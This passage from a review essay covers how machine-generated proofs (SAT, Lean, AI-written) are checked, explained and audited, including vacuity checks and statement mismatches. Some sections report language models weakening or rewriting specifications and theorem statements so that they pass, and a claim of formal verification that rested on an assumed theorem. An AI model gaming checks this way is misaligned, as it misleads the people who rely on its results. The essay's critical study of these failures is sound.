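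Step-by-step explanations have also become faster to produce. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the proof that a solver has already written. Such a proof can contain long clauses about variables that the user never defined. To be readable, each step should instead derive a simple fact from the user's own constraints. The program therefore deletes each unsuitable step and passes its reasons on to the later steps that relied on it. It then replaces the solver's constraints with the user's and removes unnecessary parts. This was up to 100 times faster than building an explanation from scratch, with only a limited effect on its length. *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (2025) also starts from solver proofs, and uses a longer format because it is more readable than the compact ones.

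If the solver's proof contains no simple facts, the conversion deletes the unsuitable steps and leaves a single step from the constraints to the contradiction. The Pythagorean proof consists mostly of clauses about many numbers at once, so it would probably shrink to a few steps that no reader could follow, because each would depend on thousands of triples.

### Is a checked proof enough?

Heule and colleagues describe SAT proofs as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". Heule and Kullmann acknowledge in their manuscript's abstract that the Pythagorean proof led to scepticism about whether it has any "meaning". They report three objections: such a proof adds nothing to our understanding of the problem, it is hard to generalise, and errors seem more likely when nobody understands the argument.

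The hexagon result is evidence against the third objection. Both mistakes were in the part that people could read, and the verified checker found no errors in the rest. One of the Lean researchers adapted the encoding to prove a related theorem about 17 points without understanding that part of the proof. Subercaseaux and colleagues report that the researcher still had full confidence in the result because the kernel had checked every step.

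That confidence requires a proof that can be checked. An earlier SAT computation found that if we colour the numbers from 1 to 1,132 with two colours, some six equally spaced numbers must share a colour. It ran for months on several clusters and on special hardware but recorded no proof, so nobody can confirm that it covered every case.

The objection about generality is harder to answer. Paul Erdős conjectured that for any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, and any limit, we can choose a spacing d so that the running total of every d-th term eventually passes that limit in either the positive or negative direction. A SAT solver proved this for a limit of 2, but the proof is about a gigabyte long and gives no information about a limit of 3. A mathematical proof later covered every limit. Like the SAT proof for a limit of 2, the Pythagorean proof covers only one case, that of two colours. With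 three colours, Heule and Kullmann found a valid colouring up to ten million, and they suspect that nobody may ever be able to prove that such colourings must eventually fail.

Heule and Kullmann's main defence is that people often need an answer more than an explanation. When the same methods show that a railway system has no unsafe run, they consider knowing this more important than understanding why, provided we can trust the answer. This is convincing when the specification is correct and the only decision is whether to accept a fixed system. An engineer who wants to redesign the system also needs to know which parts made it safe. An unsat core can sometimes show this. According to Heule and Kullmann, cores are often small for hardware designs, but for colouring problems they include most of the formula and offer little insight.

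They also argue that some short statements, which they call "alien", may have only very long proofs. Refusing to study these statements would leave random holes in our knowledge. *Explaining Necessary Truths* (2025) similarly argues that unless people have some faculty of insight that machines lack, they face the same limits as SAT solvers, and there should be many truths that are hard or impossible to simplify.

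Nobody has shown that the Pythagorean result is one of them. Heule and colleagues leave open whether it has a proof that people can read, and such a proof can appear after the computer's, as happened with the Erdős problem. Even then, Heule and Kullmann expect the exact number, 7,825, to depend on the computer's long proof.

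## Making AI-written Lean proofs readable

A SAT proof may contain no idea that a person could learn. An AI-written Lean proof is more promising because it uses the definitions and theorems that mathematicians use. But someone who wants to know why the result holds has to recover the argument from code written for Lean's kernel to check.

### A theorem about almost all primes

Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) describe one such recovery in *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular*. They work with the company Axiom Math, which is developing an AI system called AxiomProver. They gave AxiomProver one file that stated a conjecture in ordinary mathematical language and another that named the version of Lean to use. AxiomProver returned a Lean version of the statement and a complete Lean proof, with no human help.

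The theorem concerns the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions B₂, B₄, B₆ and so on that appears in many parts of number theory. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer showed that Fermat's Last Theorem holds for every exponent p that is a "regular" prime, meaning that p divides none of the numerators of B₂, B₄, …, Bₚ₋₃. The prime 691, for example, is irregular because it divides the numerator of B₁₂, which is −691/2730. Mathematicians expect about 39% of primes to be irregular.

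The new theorem shows that almost all primes pass a weaker test, which looks only at the Bernoulli numbers up to index

√p / (log p)^α

where α is any fixed number greater than ½. For 691 this limit is at most 10, so B₁₂ doesn't count and 691 passes.

The idea behind the proof is that a number of limited size can't have very many prime factors. To count the primes up to X that fail, let m = √X / (log X)^α:

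1. Multiply the numerators of B₂, B₄, …, B₂ₘ together and call the product P. Apart from a few small primes, every prime up to X that fails the test divides P.
2. The numerators are not too large, so log P is at most a constant times m² log m.
3. A large number n has at most a constant times log n / log log n different prime factors. For P, this comes to a constant times m².
4. So at most a constant times X / (log X)^2α primes fail. There are about X / log X primes up to X, so the share that fails shrinks to zero, because 2α is greater than 1.

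A specialist can follow this quickly, and Chen and colleagues describe the methods as standard. The Lean proof has about 3,500 lines and at first glance does not resemble the argument above. More than 1,000 of those lines establish a bound on the denominators of the Bernoulli numbers, which the paper gets by citing a classical theorem. Much of the rest is bookkeeping that a mathematician would leave out, and the steps often come in whatever order suits the library. Because reformatting the file would not have been enough, Chen and colleagues had to digest it, reconstruct the ideas and write a new account, which they did without AI.

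The blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human proof's length the "de Bruijn factor". Its author suspects that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few theorems from that field exist in Lean. The formal proof for the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions has roughly 120,000 lines, far more than AxiomProver's.

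The kernel checked the Lean file, but only the people who wrote and read the paper checked that its rewritten proof is correct. The paper's conclusions about a conjecture of Kummer and Vandiver also rely on published theorems that AxiomProver did not formalize. An overseer therefore has to rely on the Lean file for certainty and read the paper to understand the theorem.

In a separate experiment with extra resources, AxiomProver found that the constant in the theorem can be 10 for every value of α. Chen and colleagues added this to the paper as a remark and published the Lean proof. The same run also showed that the bound on denominators can be derived without the classical theorem.

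### A Lean proof beside its prose

*Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small proof that shows where the extra length comes from. The theorem is that the numbers two sets have in common are the same whichever set we name first. Each line after the first consists of tactics, instructions that Lean carries out on the current goal.

| Lean | In prose |
|---|---|
| `theorem Set.inter_comm (s t : Set Nat) : s ∩ t = t ∩ s := by` | For any sets of numbers s and t, the intersection of s and t equals the intersection of t and s. |
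| `ext x; constructor` | Take any number x. We show that if x is in the first intersection it is in the second, and then the reverse. |
| `intro h` | Suppose x is in s ∩ t. |
| `rw [Set.mem_inter_iff] at h ⊢` | This means that x is in s and x is in t. We want "x is in t and x is in s". |
| `exact h.symm` | Swap the two halves. |
| `intro h` | Now suppose x is in t ∩ s. |
| `rw [Set.mem_inter_iff] at h ⊢` | Use the definition again. |
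| `exact h.symm` | Swap the two halves again. |

A textbook version would be "this is clear from the definition". The Lean version includes every step, but it gives the trivial steps as much room as an important one. It also makes the same argument twice.

### How AI proofs differ from human ones

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) tests whether AI-written proofs have distinctive patterns by measuring the fully expanded proofs that Lean's kernel checks. It compares 96 projects from a large library of mathematics written by OpenAI's models with mathlib (Lean's main library) and two research projects written by people.

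One measurement concerns intermediate claims. Suppose we know that a ≤ b and b ≤ c, and want to prove that a ≤ c + 1. We could first state the claim "a ≤ c" and then use it, or we could go straight to the conclusion. The claim appears only once, so stating it makes the proof slightly longer. A claim shortens a proof only if the proof uses it repeatedly. If its own proof has size s and the main proof uses it u times, stating it saves space when

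(u − 1) × s > u + 1

A claim with a proof of size 10 that is used three times saves 20 in size and adds 4. Aryal calculated how large each proof would be without any of its claims and compared that with its original size.

The second measurement covers missed opportunities for reuse. A program searches the expanded proof for identical pieces and calculates how much shorter the proof would be if the author had proved each piece once and reused it. The "realized share" is the part of this possible saving that the author's own claims can achieve.

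| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that are larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Realized share | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Realized share in proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |
| Typical number of steps per theorem | 18.5 | 29.0 | 27.0 |

"Automation" here means tactics such as `omega`, which proves arithmetic statements by itself. The author writes one word, and Lean inserts a long machine-made argument into the expanded proof. No author can tidy up that argument, so the third row is the fairest comparison of how the proofs are organised. The gap is smaller in that row, but it remains.

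Aryal found that OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's mostly because they call more automation. Both OpenAI's proofs and the human research projects contain more unused assumptions than mathlib. This suggests that some apparent signs of machine authorship are signs of a draft, since mathlib's reviewers shorten and rewrite proofs before accepting them. However, the human comparison covers only 11 compiled parts from two projects.

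The differences are also smaller than they look from the percentages. Naming the missed repetitions would shrink only about 1% of OpenAI's proofs by half or more. Aryal's program recognises only identical pieces, whereas a mathematician's lemma usually covers many cases that differ in detail. The program therefore can't measure the kind of generalisation that readers value most.

### Does shorter mean clearer?

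A program can measure a proof's length more easily than it can tell whether a reader will understand it, so most tools for improving AI proofs try to shorten them. ProofOptimizer, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a language model trained to do this without human examples. As Fu and colleagues describe it, the training used data selected by length and rewarded shorter proofs. Lean can check each new version and reject any that is no longer valid. According to Aryal, ProofOptimizer more than halves the length of proofs for competition problems.

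This helps with proofs that wander. But a tool can also shorten a proof by replacing five explicit steps with one call to `omega`, which hides some of the reasoning from the reader. Aryal's figures for mathlib also suggest that shorter proofs aren't always clearer. There, 74% of the intermediate claims are used exactly once, so they make the proofs longer. Mathematicians presumably write them to divide an argument into parts that a reader can take in. So the 40% of OpenAI's proofs that would be smaller without their intermediate claims are not necessarily badly written.

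Fu and colleagues built Proof-Refactor to reorganise proofs instead of just compressing them. It works in four phases, each a separate session of the coding agent Claude Code:

1. **Extraction.** A second language model suggests fragments of the proof that could stand alone. A tool turns each into a separate theorem and drops the variables it doesn't need. In the example about sets, the fragments are "if x is in s ∩ t, then x is in t ∩ s" and its reverse.
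2. **Design.** The agent groups similar fragments, and the second model proposes general lemmas to replace them. One lemma would be enough for the two fragments about sets, since they differ only in the names of the sets.
3. **Proof.** The agent proves each new lemma, with the original fragment as a guide.
4. **Repair.** The agent rewrites the main proof so that it calls the lemmas, deletes the temporary theorems and adds comments.

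The test set consisted of AI-written proofs of problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. Fu and colleagues compared Proof-Refactor with Claude Code using an existing set of refactoring instructions. Another language model scored the results:

| | Existing instructions | Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|
| 96 older problems: readability | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| 96 older problems: words removed | 4.0% | 6.5% |
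| 12 problems from 2025: readability | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| 12 problems from 2025: words removed | 8.3% | 4.5% |

On the 2025 problems, Proof-Refactor removed about half as many words as its rival but scored higher for readability. This is some evidence that cutting more words doesn't always make a proof more readable, but there are reasons to be cautious about the scores. People who reviewed 28 of the problems agreed with the model about which version was better in 75% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scoring rules also reward general, reusable lemmas, which Proof-Refactor is designed to produce.

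### Changing only the order

Reordering the steps of a proof can also make it easier to follow, without removing any of them. Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026), in *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, compare reading a proof to watching a lecturer at a chalkboard, who writes down each result and erases it once no later step uses it. A good order keeps the board as empty as possible.

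Suppose a proof has five steps. D follows from B and C, and the conclusion E follows from A and D. Both of these orders are valid:

| Order | Results on the board after each step | Maximum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 9 |
| B, C, D, A, E | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 7 |

The first order introduces A too early, so the audience has to remember it while the lecturer derives D. The maximum is the size of the board the proof needs. Lindsay and colleagues use the total to estimate how much sustained effort it takes to follow the proof.

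Finding the best order for a large proof takes too long, so the program uses a rule of thumb. It starts from the conclusion and works back through the facts that the conclusion depends on. Where a step needs several facts, the program presents the one with the most demanding derivation first, so that readers don't have to keep the simpler ones in mind while they follow it.

They applied this to 47,248 proofs in the main library of Metamath, a proof assistant much simpler than Lean. In 29,338 of them, no two steps use the same result. For these, the best combined rule reduced the maximum by 12% and the total by 14% on average. For the others, the reductions were 24% and 25%. Reordering the entire library took under four seconds. In the proof that there is no largest prime, the original order introduces a fact in step 1 and first uses it in step 48. The program moves it to step 47, which lowers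 the maximum from 9 to 6 and the total from 224 to 137.

The baseline is weak, though. Metamath stores proofs in an order that suits its checker, and a random choice of which branch to present first did about as well. The measures can also disagree. In one proof, the new order needed a larger board but had a smaller total. In another, it improved both but slightly increased the average distance between a fact and its use, which earlier research treated as a sign of poor legibility. Lindsay and colleagues did not test any of the orders on readers. A crowded "board" may also matter less on paper than in a lecture, because readers can look back.

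### Linking prose to formal steps

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) keeps the proof in prose and uses Lean to make it interactive. One example is the theorem that if x is a whole number greater than 2, then x² − 1 is not prime. The reader moves a slider to choose x, and the tool shows what each step of the written proof means for that number. At x = 2, the value of x² − 1 is 3, which is prime, and the tool marks the steps that fail. The reader can also click on a fact to see which earlier steps it depends on.

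The tool prepares a proof in four stages:

1. A coding agent writes a Lean proof that follows the written one, with the same variable names and the same order of steps.
2. A language model links each sentence to the matching lines of Lean.
3. The agent records what Lean knows before and after each line, and the differences show which facts depend on which.
4. Lean runs the proof on the chosen number, and the tool inserts the resulting values into sentences that a language model has prepared.

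Lean supplies the values but not the links or the surrounding sentences, so those can be wrong. In one proof from the study, the tool correctly recovered 19 of the 22 dependencies between steps. Linking can also fail when the written proof and the Lean proof are both correct. For the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, the written proof factored n² − 1 into (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof replaced n with 2k + 1, so the two had no matching steps.

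Sixteen computer science students each spent 15 minutes studying one pair of theorems with the tool and 15 minutes studying another pair as plain text with Google's chatbot Gemini. They then answered questions from memory.

| | Explorable Proofs | Plain text and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for answers about the proofs (0 to 3) | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Answers that referred to specific steps | 38% | 11% |
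| Steps in the right place in an ordering puzzle | 59% | 64% |
| Students who preferred it | 13 | 3 |

Three of the four differences are statistically significant, all but the one in the ordering puzzle. An instructor who didn't know which tool each student had used also compared the students' descriptions of the proofs, and preferred those written with Explorable Proofs in 78% of comparisons for one theorem and 90% for the other.

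The descriptions are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. For the theorem that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square, one student wrote out the algebra and another described the same method in words. The instructor preferred the algebra because the verbal version was imprecise. A tool that displays worked algebra may simply encourage students to write algebra.

The answers to the other questions are more convincing. For one question, students had to say how the theorem could be generalised. A student who had used Explorable Proofs saw that the numbers can be further apart if the added constant changes too. For instance, n(n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) + 16 is also always a perfect square, and for n = 1 it is 121, or 11². A student who had used Gemini thought the constant had to stay at 1. Noticing that the constant can change requires some idea of why the proof works.

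However, Explorable Proofs starts with a readable proof and generates Lean to match it. Chen and colleagues instead had a Lean proof with no readable version. The tool could help a reader of their paper only if someone first wrote a second Lean proof that follows the paper. So far, Kambhamettu and colleagues have shown that the approach works for short undergraduate proofs with numbers as inputs.

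### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, almost 5,000 times as many as AxiomProver's. Alpöge did not publish a readable paper with it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said the paper was over 250,000 pages long, then said that this was a joke and that it was 60,000. He had made no effort to keep the proof short and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

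Establishing that the proof is correct took about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded on the day of the release that every file compiled and that two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof. One of them needed only 28 minutes. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and mathlib declared full confidence in the result. (Whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis is a separate question, which several people also checked.)

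Understanding it is taking longer. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Readers have started by dividing the proof into parts. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, maps it in 14 components and summarises the argument in three stages:

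1. Tools from modern number theory show that certain sums over prime numbers stay below a limit only slightly larger than √x. This holds throughout ranges that start as far out as we like.
2. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push those sums above the limit, so there is none.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line. A zero to the left would have a partner to the right, so there are none on the left either.

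The guide also isolates the last two stages. In Lean, they form a separate theorem, "if the sums stay below the limit, the Riemann hypothesis holds", which two kernels have checked. A mathematician can study that theorem without reading any code for the first stage, which is the hardest.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, has come closest to a conventional paper. With the help of three AI systems, he produced a 164-page draft in a day and a 265-page version the day after. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, in the style of classical number theory. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. So the drafts have made the surrounding argument readable much faster than the hardest part, the proof of the inequality.

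A shorter version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November, and mathematicians have begun to teach one another the argument. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it. At a congress that summer, Terence Tao had argued that mathematicians should give more credit for this kind of work, which he calls "proof digestion". In McBurnett's account, the last stage for Tao is to give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that an argument nobody can understand or share is not a proof.

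Outside researchers have made more progress with OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication. In October 2026 the company published a method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, and in November Andreas Maier reported that other researchers had since proved for themselves that it works. This is better evidence of understanding than rerunning a kernel, because they had to construct their own argument. The proof that no method can be faster appeared only on 24 November. OpenAI's six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly, are dated 4 December, so mathematicians have had almost no time to study them.

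## Whether a verified proof answers the question that was asked

Rerunning a kernel on a Lean proof confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the Lean file. If that statement differs from the intended theorem, the proof can be valid and still answer a different question. Hardware engineers had already met this problem with model checkers, which sometimes report that a design satisfies a specification when the specification tests nothing.

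### Empty passes

A circuit that never receives a request satisfies the specification "every request is eventually granted", or G (request → F grant), because there is nothing to grant. Engineers call such a pass vacuous. Chockler cites IBM engineers who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the circuit's environment.

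Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi gave the general test. Replace one part of the specification with its worst value, meaning whichever of "true" and "false" makes the specification harder to satisfy, and run the model checker again. If the system still passes, the replaced part made no difference and the original pass was vacuous. For "F grant" the worst value is false, and for "request" it is true. Here are the results for three circuits:

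| Specification | Never any requests or grants | Requests possible, grants only on request | Requests possible, grants every second step regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | passes | passes | passes |
| "F grant" replaced: there is never a request | passes | fails | fails |
| "request" replaced: there is always another grant to come | fails | fails | passes |

Only the middle circuit fails both altered specifications, so only its original pass depends on requests as well as grants.

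A failed replacement also gives the engineer an example of how the original specification passes, called a witness. When the model checker rejects "there is never a request", it prints a run that contains a request. The original specification holds on every run, so this run must also contain the grant. The engineer can read the run to check whether it shows the situation the specification was meant for.

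The same test catches the traffic-light controller that keeps both lights red all day. Replacing "the north light is green" with true changes the specification from "the lights are never both green" to "the east light is never green", which this controller also satisfies. The repaired controller fails this new specification, and the witness is a run in which the east light turns green. But the vacuity test does not detect that the repaired controller can leave a driver waiting forever, because nobody wrote a requirement about waiting.

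The test can also give false alarms. Chockler's example is G (p ∨ q) on a system where p and q are both always true. Replacing either one with false doesn't change the verdict, so the test reports both as irrelevant, although the system would fail the property if both were false. The contingencies behind IBM's red dots solve this too, because once we suppose p is false, the verdict depends on q.

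Coverage checks alter the system instead of the specification. The checker flips one value in one state of the model and tests whether the specification still holds. If it does, the specification doesn't cover that value. At the crossing, no change to the pedestrian button can make both lights green, so a coverage check would report the button as uncovered. An engineer might then realise that no requirement mentions pedestrians.

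An uncovered value can still matter. Chockler describes a run with one request followed by three grants. Removing any one grant leaves two, so none counts as covered, even though the specification would fail if all three were removed. Each grant has a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

### When a language model writes the specification

Vacuity and coverage checks become more important when the same language model writes both the system model and the properties to check. In *UPPAAi*, Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026) connect a language model to UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing. The user describes a requirement in ordinary language, the language model writes or edits the system model and the properties, and UPPAAL checks the model against the properties. The researchers warn that a language model can choose the wrong abstraction, write a vacuous property, or weaken a property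 until it passes. They propose trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken version of the system model.

In one of their seven case studies, a user asked Claude to check an existing model of a conveyor belt. A piston should push black boxes off the belt, while red boxes travel to the end. UPPAAL found that a black box could reach the end. The controller had only one timer, so a second black box restarted it before the first had reached the piston. Claude gave each black box its own timer, and this property then passed:

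Whenever the system is at rest, every black box is off the belt and every red box is at the end.

A system that never comes to rest would satisfy this vacuously, so Claude also had UPPAAL confirm that the intended final state was reachable, which provides a witness. Claude then put the single timer back, and the property failed, as it should. The property is still weaker than "every box is eventually sorted", which fails because the model allows endless idling. A reader who saw only the word "verified" would not know which of the two properties had passed.

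A result can look good for the wrong reason, as happened with a controller for a storm-water pond. The user wanted to prevent overflow while keeping the water as high as possible, between 1 and 2.5 metres. Opening and closing the outlet at random caused an overflow in at most 5% of simulated days, about as rarely as the controller UPPAAL had learned. But random control kept the average level at 0.22 metres, against 1.32 metres for the learned controller. A test for overflow alone would not distinguish the learned controller from one that leaves the pond nearly empty.

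UPPAAL corrected Claude several times. In a study of network schedules, Claude predicted a 1 in 64 chance of a missed deadline, and UPPAAL found 2 in 64. Comparing statistical results with an exhaustive search also exposed defects in Claude's statistical version of the model.

Such comparisons can't catch some errors. When Claude modelled each device's clock as having a consistent error, the schedule tolerated errors of up to two time steps. When the error could vary independently at every event, the model checker reported violations even for perfect clocks. Both verdicts are correct for their models, and only someone who knows the hardware can tell which model describes it. Dolog and colleagues leave that judgement to the domain expert. Each case was a single session that the developers assessed themselves, so the study can't show how often a bad property goes undetected.

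### What to inspect in an accepted Lean proof

Lean users have a similar set of checks. They matter more now that, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), researchers use Lean as a time stamp, claiming a theorem before they have written an explanation of it. If the kernel has accepted a proof, the reader can skip its steps but still has to inspect four things:

| What to inspect | How | What might be wrong |
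|---|---|---|
| Theorem statement | Compare it with the original claim | An added assumption or a weaker conclusion |
| Definitions used in the statement | Trace each one back to mathlib | A familiar name with an unusual meaning |
| Axioms | Run the command `#print axioms` | A hard theorem that the author has declared to be an axiom |
| Placeholders | Look for `sorry`, which the same command reveals | A missing part of the proof |

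Most Lean proofs rely on three standard axioms. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty collection, and `Quot.sound` makes equivalent objects equal when we group them together. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of famous problems, accepts a solution only if it has no `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) and uses no axioms beyond these three. The collection marks its statements of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem as incomplete, so proving either would not count as a solution.

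A definition can be misleading because functions in Lean have to return a value for every input. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. Let n be the least natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). There is no such n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so r doesn't exist either. But mathlib's `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 when the set is empty. In Lean, n is therefore 0, r is 1, and the kernel accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The proof has no placeholders and needs no unusual axioms, but it is about a number that the original text failed to define.

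Sometimes the statement being proved is easier than the original question. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) calls it "particularly insidious" when a language model rewrites a question into one that is easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent. Lean users, including Vergo and Skrivan (2026), discussed a possible case online in January 2026. It involved a formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Skrivan, who remembered the project as mostly AI-generated, thought the statement was wrong and pointed out that the T belonging to each solution was a real number, and therefore finite. If T is how long the solution lasts, this is a serious mistake, because the official problem asks for solutions that last forever. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that smooth solutions exist for a short time,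 so a statement that accepted any finite T would ask for something already proved.

One safeguard is to settle the theorem's statement before anyone starts on the proof. Tools such as Comparator take a "challenge file" containing the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, and check that a submission proves exactly that theorem, so the prover can't change the question. But as Rute (2025) notes, the challenge file may state the theorem wrongly, so somebody still has to read it. Good documentation helps that reader check the statement. For instance, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* explains that it uses a one-sided derivative in time because the official problem starts at time 0 and there is no flow before that.

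### How Kevin Buzzard audits a proof

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a short version. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes this version as "digested" and "human-verified". There was no Lean proof yet.

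Less than a week later, the company Logical Intelligence told Buzzard that its system had autoformalized the whole paper, meaning that it had translated the mathematical prose into Lean by machine. The company's announcement, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), states that it "formally verified the result in Lean 4". Buzzard and a colleague, Thomas Browning, read the code. As he recounts on his blog, in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the system had actually proved this:

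a deep theorem of number theory → the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture

The Lean code assumed the theorem on the left, which takes more than 100 pages to prove. Mathematicians already accept that theorem, so the result was useful, but it did not verify the counterexample from the axioms of mathematics alone.

An assumption like this can enter a Lean file as an axiom or as a condition in the theorem's statement. `#print axioms` will list the axiom but not the condition, so people will find the condition only if they read the statement.

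A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI released a proof without the assumption. OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines in three weeks, about half as many as mathlib had accumulated in nine years. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because Lean is also a programming language and a malicious file could delete his data.

There is also a Lean proof of a weaker result about the same conjecture. According to its documentation on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the proof uses only the three standard axioms and no `sorry`. The documentation also includes a note that the theorem does not solve a benchmark problem, which requires at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. The axiom report would look the same for either theorem, so a reader who skipped the note could easily mistake the weaker result for a solution to the benchmark problem.

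In July Buzzard received a 12-page AI-written paper that claimed to answer a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. He refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which Anthropic's model Fable produced within four hours. The file had 1,076 lines. After scanning it for harmful commands, Buzzard made three checks:

1. The theorem statement used only concepts from mathlib, so a term such as `HopfAlgebra` had its usual meaning.
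2. The statement did claim that a counterexample exists.
3. The proof compiled on his own laptop.

This took him less than five minutes. He had to know the field well enough to recognise the right statement, but he did not have to follow the proof. An overseer without that knowledge could complete only the third check and would have to trust someone else for the other two.

How long such an audit takes depends more on the statement than on the length of the proof. In September Anthropic published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard compiled it himself and ran the standard checking tool. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and that two independent checkers accepted it. The theorem's statement is easy to read because it involves only whole numbers,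 addition and powers. An autoformalized textbook is harder to audit because it may introduce hundreds of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change the meaning of every later result that depends on it.

### The official question and the one experts had in mind

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI released a solution on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof and that GPT-6 Astra then formalized it in Lean in 17 hours.

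According to OpenAI's repository *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the main theorem is that for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth initial flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. This is alternative C in Charles Fefferman's official problem statement from 2000. The repository also contains a proof of alternative D, the corresponding result for flows that are periodic in space.

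Many experts had hoped for an answer without the external force. The force gives the solver a lot of freedom, since we can choose any flow that breaks down and define the force as whatever the equations need to produce it. The hard part is choosing a flow for which the force stays smooth. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without a force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but that the main problem about the equations is not.

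Comparing the Lean statement with Fefferman's text would not have revealed this, because the two agree. The official text differs from what many mathematicians wanted to know. Like the pond that avoids overflowing because it is nearly empty, the result meets the written requirement in a way that few people had in mind.

### Where the Lean proof departs from the paper

OpenAI also published a proof in ordinary prose and described the Lean repository as a formalization of its results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that the Lean code sometimes proves different intermediate results by different arguments. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but argue that it doesn't show that the prose proof is correct. They don't claim that the prose proof is wrong.

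One difference is in Lemma 8.6. The operation N takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction, and its inverse N⁻¹ recovers the function. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F in terms of the derivatives of F. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version needs m + 5, so the Lean version is weaker.

The paper's bound is not hard to check. It writes F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, and multiplies three factors, ignoring constants:

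- If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave with frequency k has size at most |k|^−(m + 4).
- Applying N⁻¹ can multiply this size by up to |k|.
- Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m.

The product is |k|^−3. In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite if the exponent is below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses |k|^−4 instead, which requires a fifth derivative. This mismatch doesn't reveal an error in the paper, but a reader who wants to rely on the paper's version has to check it separately because Lean did not check it.

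A difference in the bound numbered 10.19 goes deeper. It belongs to a proof that two solutions with the same starting data must be identical. OpenAI needs this because a theorem that no lasting smooth solution exists has to exclude every possible solution, and not only the one that OpenAI constructed. In the bound, R is the radius of the region under study, B measures the difference between the two solutions there, and A measures how steeply that difference varies:

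| | Bound, where C is a constant |
|---|---|
| Paper | (C / R) × [(B + 1) B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A / R + 1 / R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)] |

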